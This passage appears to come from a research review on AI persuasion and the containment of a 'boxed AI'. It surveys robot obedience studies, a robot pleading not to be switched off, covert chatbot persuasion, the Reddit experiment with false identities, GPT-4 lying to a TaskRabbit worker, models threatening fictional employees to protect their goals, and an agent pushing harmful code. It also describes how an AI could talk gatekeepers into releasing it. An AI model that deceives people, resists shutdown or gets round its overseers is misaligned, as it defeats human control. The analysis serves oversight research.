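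This is weak evidence that the robot manipulated anyone. About 62% of those who bet said iCub had influenced them, but no comparison group received the same offer from a sign on the wall. People who had just found five eggs had good reason to think they could find a sixth, and many were enjoying the game. Those who bet and lost felt closer to iCub afterwards than before, and this change was clearer among them than among those who won. Aroyo suggests that they felt sorry for a robot they saw as a child, since on average they put its age at about 11 or 12.

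Wolfert and colleagues also had Pepper talk to five people who thought they were testing its conversational skills. The researcher made an excuse to leave the room, and a hidden operator then spoke through the robot. In one conversation the operator said that the robot had no legs and couldn't cycle, which led naturally to questions about the person's car, age and birthplace. The operator got about one personal detail a minute. Neither this test nor the treasure hunt compared the robot with a chatbot or a paper form, so they don't contradict the earlier finding that people disclosed least to a robot in the room.

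A body could also help an AI judge whether people are telling the truth. In another experiment in Aroyo's thesis, iCub played a detective and identified lies with 75% accuracy. An AI that used the same method to check on its human helpers would still make many mistakes.

### A guide that had already failed

Overtrust means relying on a machine more than its abilities justify. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged the best-known test of overtrust in robots, a mock fire described in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a meeting room. For half of the 26 people in the main experiment, it performed badly on the way, for example by entering the wrong room and going round in circles.

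While each volunteer was reading in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer came out, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building. All 26 volunteers followed the robot instead of leaving through the door they had come in by, although exit signs marked that route.

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) also describes smaller tests, which brought the number of volunteers to 42. In one test, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter announced that it had broken down, but people still followed it once the alarm sounded. They began to question it only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

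The volunteers had some reason to follow the robot. The researchers had asked them to follow it at the start, and in the main experiment it pointed to an exit. The volunteers may also have assumed that a university would not send a faulty machine to guide them through a real fire. A laboratory should worry more about the time pressure. A person with a few seconds to decide can't check a machine's record or call a colleague, and an AI could create that pressure by announcing an emergency.

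Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, report that in simulated evacuations a single mistake could greatly reduce people's trust in a robot. An apology or a promise to do better could restore that trust, but only if the robot offered it when asking people to trust it again, not right after the mistake. The robot's physical presence might explain why people in the mock fire were more forgiving, but so might the smoke and the alarm, which the simulations didn't have.

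### Orders from a machine

Obedience studies often compare a robot with a person who gives the same orders. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues had people change the endings of computer file names by hand, in batches that grew from ten files to 5,000. When somebody wanted to stop, the experimenter pressed them to continue. The share of people who kept going for the full 80 minutes was 86% with a human experimenter and 46% with Nao, a knee-high humanoid robot.

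*Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) reported the same laboratory's results for other kinds of machine. A disc-shaped robot kept 38% of people at the task, and a box like a computer server, with lights and a voice, kept 50%. The researchers found no effect of the machine's form, although their groups were too small to rule out a modest effect. Nao's human shape seems to have given it no extra authority.

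People also obeyed humans for longer than robots in a study by Haring and colleagues, in which participants searched blurry radar images for hostile targets. When they wanted to stop, a human or robot coach urged them to go on. Civilians continued for 21.5 minutes on average with a human coach, but for less than ten with a robot.

Giving a robot more authority can make it less persuasive. The researcher Saunderson had the robot Pepper try to change people's answers in tests of memory and attention. When Pepper posed as an authority, it persuaded around 25% of men and 45% of women, according to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*. It was more persuasive when it acted as the participant's equal.

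People obeyed a robot as often as they obeyed a professor in a version of Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which a scientist ordered people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023), a professor gave the orders to 20 people and a robot gave them to another 20. For ethical reasons there were only ten buttons, which stood for shocks of up to 150 volts. In each group, 18 people pressed all ten, according to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*.

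With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 10 or 15 percentage points. Nine in ten people obeyed the professor, so the robot's obedience rate could not have been much higher. People in both groups may have been obeying the university rather than the professor or the robot. They could reasonably believe that psychologists would not let them injure anybody.

In Japan, Aroyo asked volunteers to assess the teaching of an android built to look like the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro. The android then made increasingly improper requests. Most volunteers recognized that the requests were wrong and hesitated, but they eventually obeyed and held the android morally responsible. People may find it easier to do something wrong if they can blame a machine, and a boxed AI could encourage its gatekeeper to hold it responsible.

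Wolfert and colleagues told four people that the robot Pepper would train them to clean offices. Among other chores, Pepper told them to plug a stray USB stick into a laptop and to open a sealed envelope and show it the contents. All four plugged in the stick and three opened the envelope. Both acts could be serious breaches in a real office. With only four participants, the USB result is compatible with a true compliance rate as low as 40%. The researchers also warn that people may have obeyed Pepper because it stood in for the experimenter.

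### A robot that asks to stay on

Keepers need to be able to switch off a boxed AI, so it matters whether a plea from the machine can stop them. Horstmann and colleagues tested this with the robot Nao in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018). Participants, nearly all of them students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with Nao. They then heard over a loudspeaker that they could switch it off if they liked. With about half of them, Nao objected, saying "Please do not switch me off!" and adding that it was scared.

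Of the 43 people who heard the robot object, 13 left it on, compared with only one of the other 42. Among those who tried to switch it off, people who had heard the objection waited ten seconds on average, and the rest waited about five. Some of those who left it on said they felt sorry for the robot or didn't want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, or afraid of doing something wrong.

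A friendly conversation beforehand made no detectable difference to how many people left the robot on. In half of the sessions Nao joked and talked about itself, and in the other half it was polite but impersonal. When Nao objected, people hesitated longer after the impersonal conversation, for 14 seconds compared with six, perhaps because the plea surprised them more. This is some evidence that an AI could not win protection with a few minutes of friendly conversation.

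The voice had only offered participants the option of switching Nao off, so they had no reason to do it, unlike a gatekeeper who thought the machine was dangerous. Still, 30% is a high rate for one scripted plea from a toy-like robot. A laboratory could easily avoid the problem by putting the switch in another room.

### What a language model would add

Robots with language models could do more than these machines. When a group of students asked Booth's robot whether it had "swipe", meaning a key card, it had no suitable reply and repeated its request. They let it in anyway, but a more suspicious group might have needed an explanation, and a language model could have invented one. A model could also remember each person it met and control many robots at once, whereas each robot in the door studies needed its own operator.

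Better conversation would add less in experiments where the robot's operator could already talk freely. Pepper's operator could invent a harmless-sounding reason for any question, as a language model would. A language model would improve on the operator mainly by never getting tired and by having the same conversation with thousands of people.

Speech might also reduce a language model's advantage, because the AI's lead over debaters in Hackenburg's experiments depended on long, fast replies. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a robot would need about two minutes to say one of those replies. Few people would stand in a doorway and listen for that long. A robot could show text on a screen instead, as iCub did during the treasure hunt, but it would then be persuading people in much the same way as a chatbot.

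Unlike the AIs in the text experiments, the robots in the obedience studies did no better than people who gave the same orders, and often did much worse. Those robots had only a few scripted lines, so a robot with a current model could probably do better. But the comparison gives no reason to think that a body makes an AI more persuasive than a person in the same room. The clearest advantage of a body is that it lets an AI ask for physical help on the spot, such as having someone open a door or plug in a cable.

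### Small favours and costly ones

Many of the things people did for these robots took seconds and didn't inconvenience them. Strangers often agree to such requests, especially when the robot has an obvious job. That can be enough to break containment, because some escape channels need only one trivial act from a person who doesn't know why it matters. A laboratory could forbid its staff to do anything physical for a machine without a colleague's approval, but some might break the rule. The staff in Ghent also had a strict rule, and eight out of 20 broke it for an undisguised robot.

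None of the robots got anyone to make a large sacrifice. Participants spent at most 80 minutes on a boring task or risked €7.50 they had just won. Booth and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a home robot asked people to throw away private letters or pour orange juice into a plant pot. Participants there were less willing to do things they couldn't undo. Releasing an AI could be impossible to undo, and a gatekeeper would know that.

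The experiments also provide very little evidence about loyalty, because each person spent at most an hour or two with the robot. Aroyo measured how much people liked iCub right after an enjoyable game, but after a year of working beside it they might have become attached to it or stopped noticing it. The psychologist Konrad Maj, one of the researchers behind the Polish version of Milgram's experiment, predicts in an interview published by SWPS University that people will befriend humanoid robots and perhaps even marry them, partly because a robot at home will be "always available".

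People could also suddenly stop trusting robots. Booth and colleagues doubt that the students would have been so helpful if they had heard about a real break-in by a robot. A robot that needed someone to open one door would be inside before the news spread, but a robot that needed the same people's help for months would succeed only if they never heard about the break-in.

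## What deployed AI systems have got people to believe and do

In most of the text and robot experiments, people had agreed to spend time with the machine, but someone using a chatbot at home has their own purpose and can stop at any time. Evidence from this everyday use is messier than evidence from controlled trials, and several of the best-known cases involved more human effort than retellings suggest.

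### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company that controls a popular chatbot could secretly instruct it to influence its users. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well this would work. They built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial one and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups.

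The first group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, but at the end of the eight weeks had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it can come up in conversations about jobs, money or AI.

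On a five-point scale, eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted views by 0.05 points (0.034 standard deviations), while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.49 points (0.36 standard deviations). On a scale from 0 to 100, those shifts would be about 1 point and 12 points. The 12-point shift is close to the 13 points that Hackenburg's group measured in Britain, so these voters were about as open to persuasion as the volunteers in other studies, but the covert arguments reached them in a different way.

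The covert chatbot's argument about basic income often didn't reach its users. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, although the researchers paid people to have at least ten a week. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had not encountered the subject once. The researchers then added an economics story to everybody's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still never saw the argument.

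Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who did receive a covert argument was 0.068, twice the overall figure but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical covert conversation also had only about 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. The effect of the covert remarks also seems to have faded, since the estimate was higher among people who'd had an opening for the subject in the last day.

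| How the argument reached people | Subject | Shift (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Covert remarks over eight weeks, whole group | Basic income | 0.034 |
| Covert remarks, people who received at least one | Basic income | 0.068 |
| Covert remarks, people who received one and had an opening in the last day | Basic income | 0.14 |
| Assigned discussion with a covertly biased chatbot | Social media | 0.17 |
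| One open argument | Basic income | 0.36 |

The table's social media row comes from a smaller test during the first four weeks, in which the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. The chatbot gave some participants a balanced account and others a favourable one. The favourable account shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Covert bias therefore had a moderate effect when people had to stay on the subject.

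Participants noticed the covert persuasion a little, rating the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, so a company might lose customers by covertly persuading them, although participants didn't use the chatbot less during the study.

A determined company could probably persuade people more effectively. The researchers told the chatbot to raise the subject at most once in a conversation, and they didn't train it to be persuasive. Participants had used it for only four weeks. On the other hand, they knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasion, and people would have been harder to persuade on a subject they had stronger opinions about.

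### The unauthorised experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich reported much larger effects from an experiment on people who didn't know they were taking part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team posted AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their view, they award its writer a "delta".

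*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary, reports that 17% of the AI's comments earned a delta when it saw only the original post. The rate was 18% when it also had guesses about the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, and 9% for a version trained to imitate the forum's successful comments. The rate for ordinary commenters was about 3%.

The comparison with ordinary commenters is weak, because nobody randomly assigned posts to a human or an AI. Many of the humans presumably wrote one quick comment, while the AI system drafted sixteen replies to each post and used another model to choose the best. The team also dropped every post that its author later deleted, leaving 478 of 1,061. If people were more likely to delete a post when the discussion went badly, the reported rates are too high. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped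 study after backlash* gives totals of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%, although the two counts don't cover the same comments.

A delta is also easy to give. The people who awarded one had asked for counterarguments and could award it for a partial change of mind, and nobody followed up with them a month later.

Many of the comments made false claims about who wrote them. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of them after Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive, and found that 43% claimed some personal identity. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Nobody knows how many deltas depended on these false identities. To the extent that they did,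 the result doesn't apply to a gatekeeper, who knows that the writer is an AI.

The team had no consent from the people it was trying to persuade, and it told the moderators only after it had finished. It falsely told the models that users had given informed consent and that there was no need to worry about ethics, The Decoder reports. The university's ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand, but its advice was not binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning but maintained that the risks had been minimal. Reddit banned the accounts, and the team decided not to publish.

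### The gap between the laboratory and the world

These two experiments bear on a dispute about how much the laboratory results mean. Tadepalli, writing just after the American midterm elections of November 2026, argues that AI's persuasive power hasn't carried over to the real world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending and lost badly. If the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than their polls predicted, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

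This is weak evidence about conversational AI because it concerns advertisements made with AI, while the large laboratory effects came from conversations. Polls are also wrong for many reasons, and a four-point error could easily hide an AI effect of a point or two.

Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more useful because they show the stage at which most voters dropped out. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% replied. Of those, 10–20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that would be 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 long conversations.

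Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. OpenAI's first report on them covered five operations, none of which gained a real audience, and many operators had ChatGPT reply to their own posts because nobody else did. But the report could not include operations that OpenAI never noticed. Tadepalli then asks whether anyone has ever seen a bot account change a person's mind. This is a poor test because people may not recognize a persuasive bot. The Zurich team said that no Reddit user ever suggested its comments came from an AI.

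Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, says that persuading people is the easy part and getting their attention is the hard part. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, similarly distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. Simon reports that Chen, Kalla and colleagues put the cost of persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, at $48–75 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaigning. That saving is modest given that chatbots outperform professional canvassers by a factor of three once a conversation has begun.

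Even researchers who found large effects accept this. David Rand, who helped run several of the laboratory studies, points out that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them (AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026).

Linch (2026) tries to rank AI's overall persuasive ability in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, which Forethought published in October 2026. The scale has four levels, from the median human to superhuman, and Linch puts current AI between the median human and the median professional at their own job. The experiments alone would suggest a higher ranking, but Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to be happening in the world.

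Linch nevertheless takes the Reddit study seriously because it was unethical and unfair, as any attempt by an AI to take power would be. OpenAI once asked contractors to rate GPT-4o's arguments on similar questions, and they placed it at about the 78th percentile of human writers. The live accounts on Reddit, which were free to lie, reached about the 98th. But the two tests also used different judges and different ways of producing the arguments, so lying may have contributed little to the gap.

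Much of this disagreement comes from counting different things as persuasion. Hackenburg's group measured what happens once a conversation has started. Linch also counts attracting attention, building relationships and changing what whole communities take for granted. An AI could be better than any canvasser at persuading someone already in conversation and worse than an average salesperson at the others. If few people have yet used AI well for persuasion, its small effect so far is weak evidence of what it could do.

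### A listener who is paid to listen

The arguments of Tadepalli, Simon and Rand all depend on people being free to ignore an AI. A gatekeeper isn't, because their job is to read what the AI writes. A boxed AI also doesn't have to compete for attention with television, friends and other chatbots. If it openly argues for its release, the effect of Velez's open conversation is a better guide to its influence than the effect of eight weeks of covert remarks.

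Some protection remains, though, because a gatekeeper can pay attention to the AI without considering whether to release it. If a laboratory used a boxed AI only for chemistry, remarks about the AI's own freedom would be out of place, and a colleague who read the log would notice them. Velez's chatbot found an opening in only 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had picked a subject that came up easily. Keepers could make openings rarer still by limiting what the gatekeeper may discuss.

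Long contact would weaken this protection somewhat. If 3.4% of conversations contained a covert remark, a gatekeeper who had 50 conversations a week would meet nearly 90 such remarks in a year, while Velez's participants received two or three in eight weeks. It isn't clear that the extra remarks would matter. In the experiment, the third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views moved no further. Even that top third averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations, so the result doesn't show what effect ninety would have.

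Limiting an AI to one subject also fails if it can reach its goal while discussing that subject. For example, an AI limited to chemistry could argue that the chemists should connect it to a laboratory instrument.

A more capable AI might be able to influence people who haven't chosen to talk to it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that such an AI could target a person's allies and everything they see online, so that they might be unable to avoid it even if they tried. This argument applies to an AI that is already widely deployed. A boxed AI would have to get past its gatekeeper first, but the gatekeeper might be talking to another copy of the same model at home if the model were also in public use.

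### Attachment without a plan

People have also taken an AI's side when no person had planned it and, as far as anyone can tell, the AI hadn't either. In late 2021 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, began testing whether a chatbot system called LaMDA produced discriminatory language. He came to believe it was a person with feelings and rights. He presented his case to Google's executives, who rejected it, and by his own account he introduced LaMDA to a lawyer. In June 2022 Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules. He then published an interview with LaMDA, and Google dismissed him in July.

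Lemoine did much to shape that interview. Early on, he told LaMDA that he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. A language model trained to continue a dialogue plausibly tends to accept such a premise. Lemoine and a collaborator also assembled the published text from several sessions.

The episode is still close to what containment researchers fear. An employee whom Google had assigned to examine a system became its advocate and risked his job for it. However, he didn't widen its access, and no public account suggests that he tried to copy or release it. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had reached such conclusions.

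A laboratory could try to exclude people like Lemoine, but he acted for a sincere moral reason. Whether some AI systems could deserve moral concern is a serious question, and a laboratory that hired only people who refused to consider it might end up with staff whose judgment is worse in other ways.

Far more people became attached to OpenAI's GPT-4o. In April 2025 an update made the model so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said it had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, and that this may have favoured agreeable answers. A model can therefore become good at pleasing people simply because their ratings reward it for doing so.

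On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users demanded it back. Some described losing a friend, while others preferred its writing or objected to having no choice. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that the protest surprised some OpenAI researchers, and that GPT-4o had not been trying to build a loyal following. The supplement suggests that an AI that did try could achieve much more.

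OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, after saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. People protested again, but the company went ahead. Attached users had kept the model available for about six more months. They had influence because they were paying customers, and they lost most of it when other customers switched to other models.

A boxed AI has no subscribers to defend it, but the case shows that users of a public AI system can make it harder to withdraw, even though none of them controls whether it runs. Many people could be attached to such a system. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, or about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users at the time.

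People may not recognise their own attachment to an AI. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) presents research from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that followed people over time, and reports that they sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. A laboratory that asked its gatekeepers whether they liked talking to the AI might therefore miss the ones who had become dependent on it. In the same research, models moderately inclined to build a relationship produced the strongest attachment.

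### People as an AI's hands

The best-known case of a person doing a job for an AI took place before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, was testing whether the model could gather resources and act independently. GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, apparently as a joke, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had trouble seeing, and the worker solved the puzzle.

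The researchers set the goal, suggested TaskRabbit and operated the web browser, which GPT-4 couldn't do, though retellings often suggest that the model thought of everything and acted alone. GPT-4 did come up with the lie. OpenAI reported that the model was ineffective at gathering resources and copying itself without help. The case shows that a model could deceive a person who had briefly wondered whether it was a robot, but the worker was doing a few moments of ordinary paid work and had very little reason to insist on the truth.

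AI agents have since organised gatherings. In the AI Village, a project run by the nonprofit Sage, several agents work together in public on goals that people give them. In 2025 their goal was to write a story and share it with 100 people in person. On 18 June, 23 people came to a park in San Francisco to hear it and vote on how it should continue.

The agents wrote the story and advertised the event. People had set the goal and supplied the computers, and spectators gave the agents advice in a public chat. A human volunteer hosted the reading because the agents couldn't be there. The agents also wasted hours on a contact list that didn't exist. The people who attended gave up part of an evening for a free and novel event, and they knew that AIs had organised it. This is evidence that agents can recruit helpers openly for something harmless, provided that many people are already following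 them.

In 2024, hundreds of people in Dublin turned up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says an AI caused this, which overstates the AI's role. People ran the website that listed the parade, and its owner said that his staff had made an honest mistake and had used AI to help with the writing. Search engines and social media then spread the listing. The incident shows that people act on false information they find online, as they did before AI.

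AI agents can also pay people to act for them. In February 2026 the software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks, such as collecting a parcel or holding up a sign. Tens of thousands of people registered within days, but there was very little work for them. Reece Rogers, a reporter for *Wired*, offered himself for hire and earned nothing. The jobs he found were mostly publicity for AI start-ups, whose owners had set up the agents and decided what they should promote.

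The early weeks of RentAHuman are therefore weak evidence of what agents would choose to have people do. But they show that many people are willing to take orders from an AI for a small fee, even if it hasn't deceived or befriended them. To get an ordinary errand done, an AI would need money and a connection to the outside world, but little skill at persuasion. Confinement is meant to deny it both money and a connection, but users of today's personal agents often provide them.

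Payment also leaves records, which is a drawback for an AI with something to hide. None of these workers did anything they had a strong reason to refuse.

### Unwanted attempts, and the cases nobody reports

In the cases described so far, the AI was either following somebody's instructions or had no discernible aim of its own. Fewer reports describe AI systems trying to influence people in ways nobody had asked for. In simulated offices that Anthropic built in 2025, models from several developers sometimes threatened a fictional employee when the scenario put the models' goals or continued operation at risk. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a model AISI was testing in July 2026 tried to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept harmful code, but the maintainer refused.

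Such reports show that an attempt is possible, but keepers also need to know how often attempts happen and how often they work. AISI counted unauthorised actions of various kinds in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%), but most of these actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and the models were running without some of the safeguards that public versions have. The institute says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. AISI's later article, *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), adds that individual examples don't show how effective AI influence is or why it works.

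Reported cases could also give the wrong success rate. People who ignore a strange message rarely tell anyone, and people who were fooled may never find out. Suppose AIs tried 100 times to get people's help and succeeded 20 times. If people reported half of the failures but only one in twenty of the successes, the public would hear of 40 failures and one success, and would put the success rate at about 2% instead of 20%. Reports could also make the success rate look too high, because journalists prefer stories in which the AI succeeds. For one famous case like GPT-4's, there might be thousands of failures too dull to report.

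Complete logs would help with this, because they let a laboratory count failures as well as successes. AISI is now auditing its past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time. With deployed systems, outsiders usually depend on someone choosing to tell them what happened. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView learned about four months of AI-written comments from a message sent by the people who had posted them.
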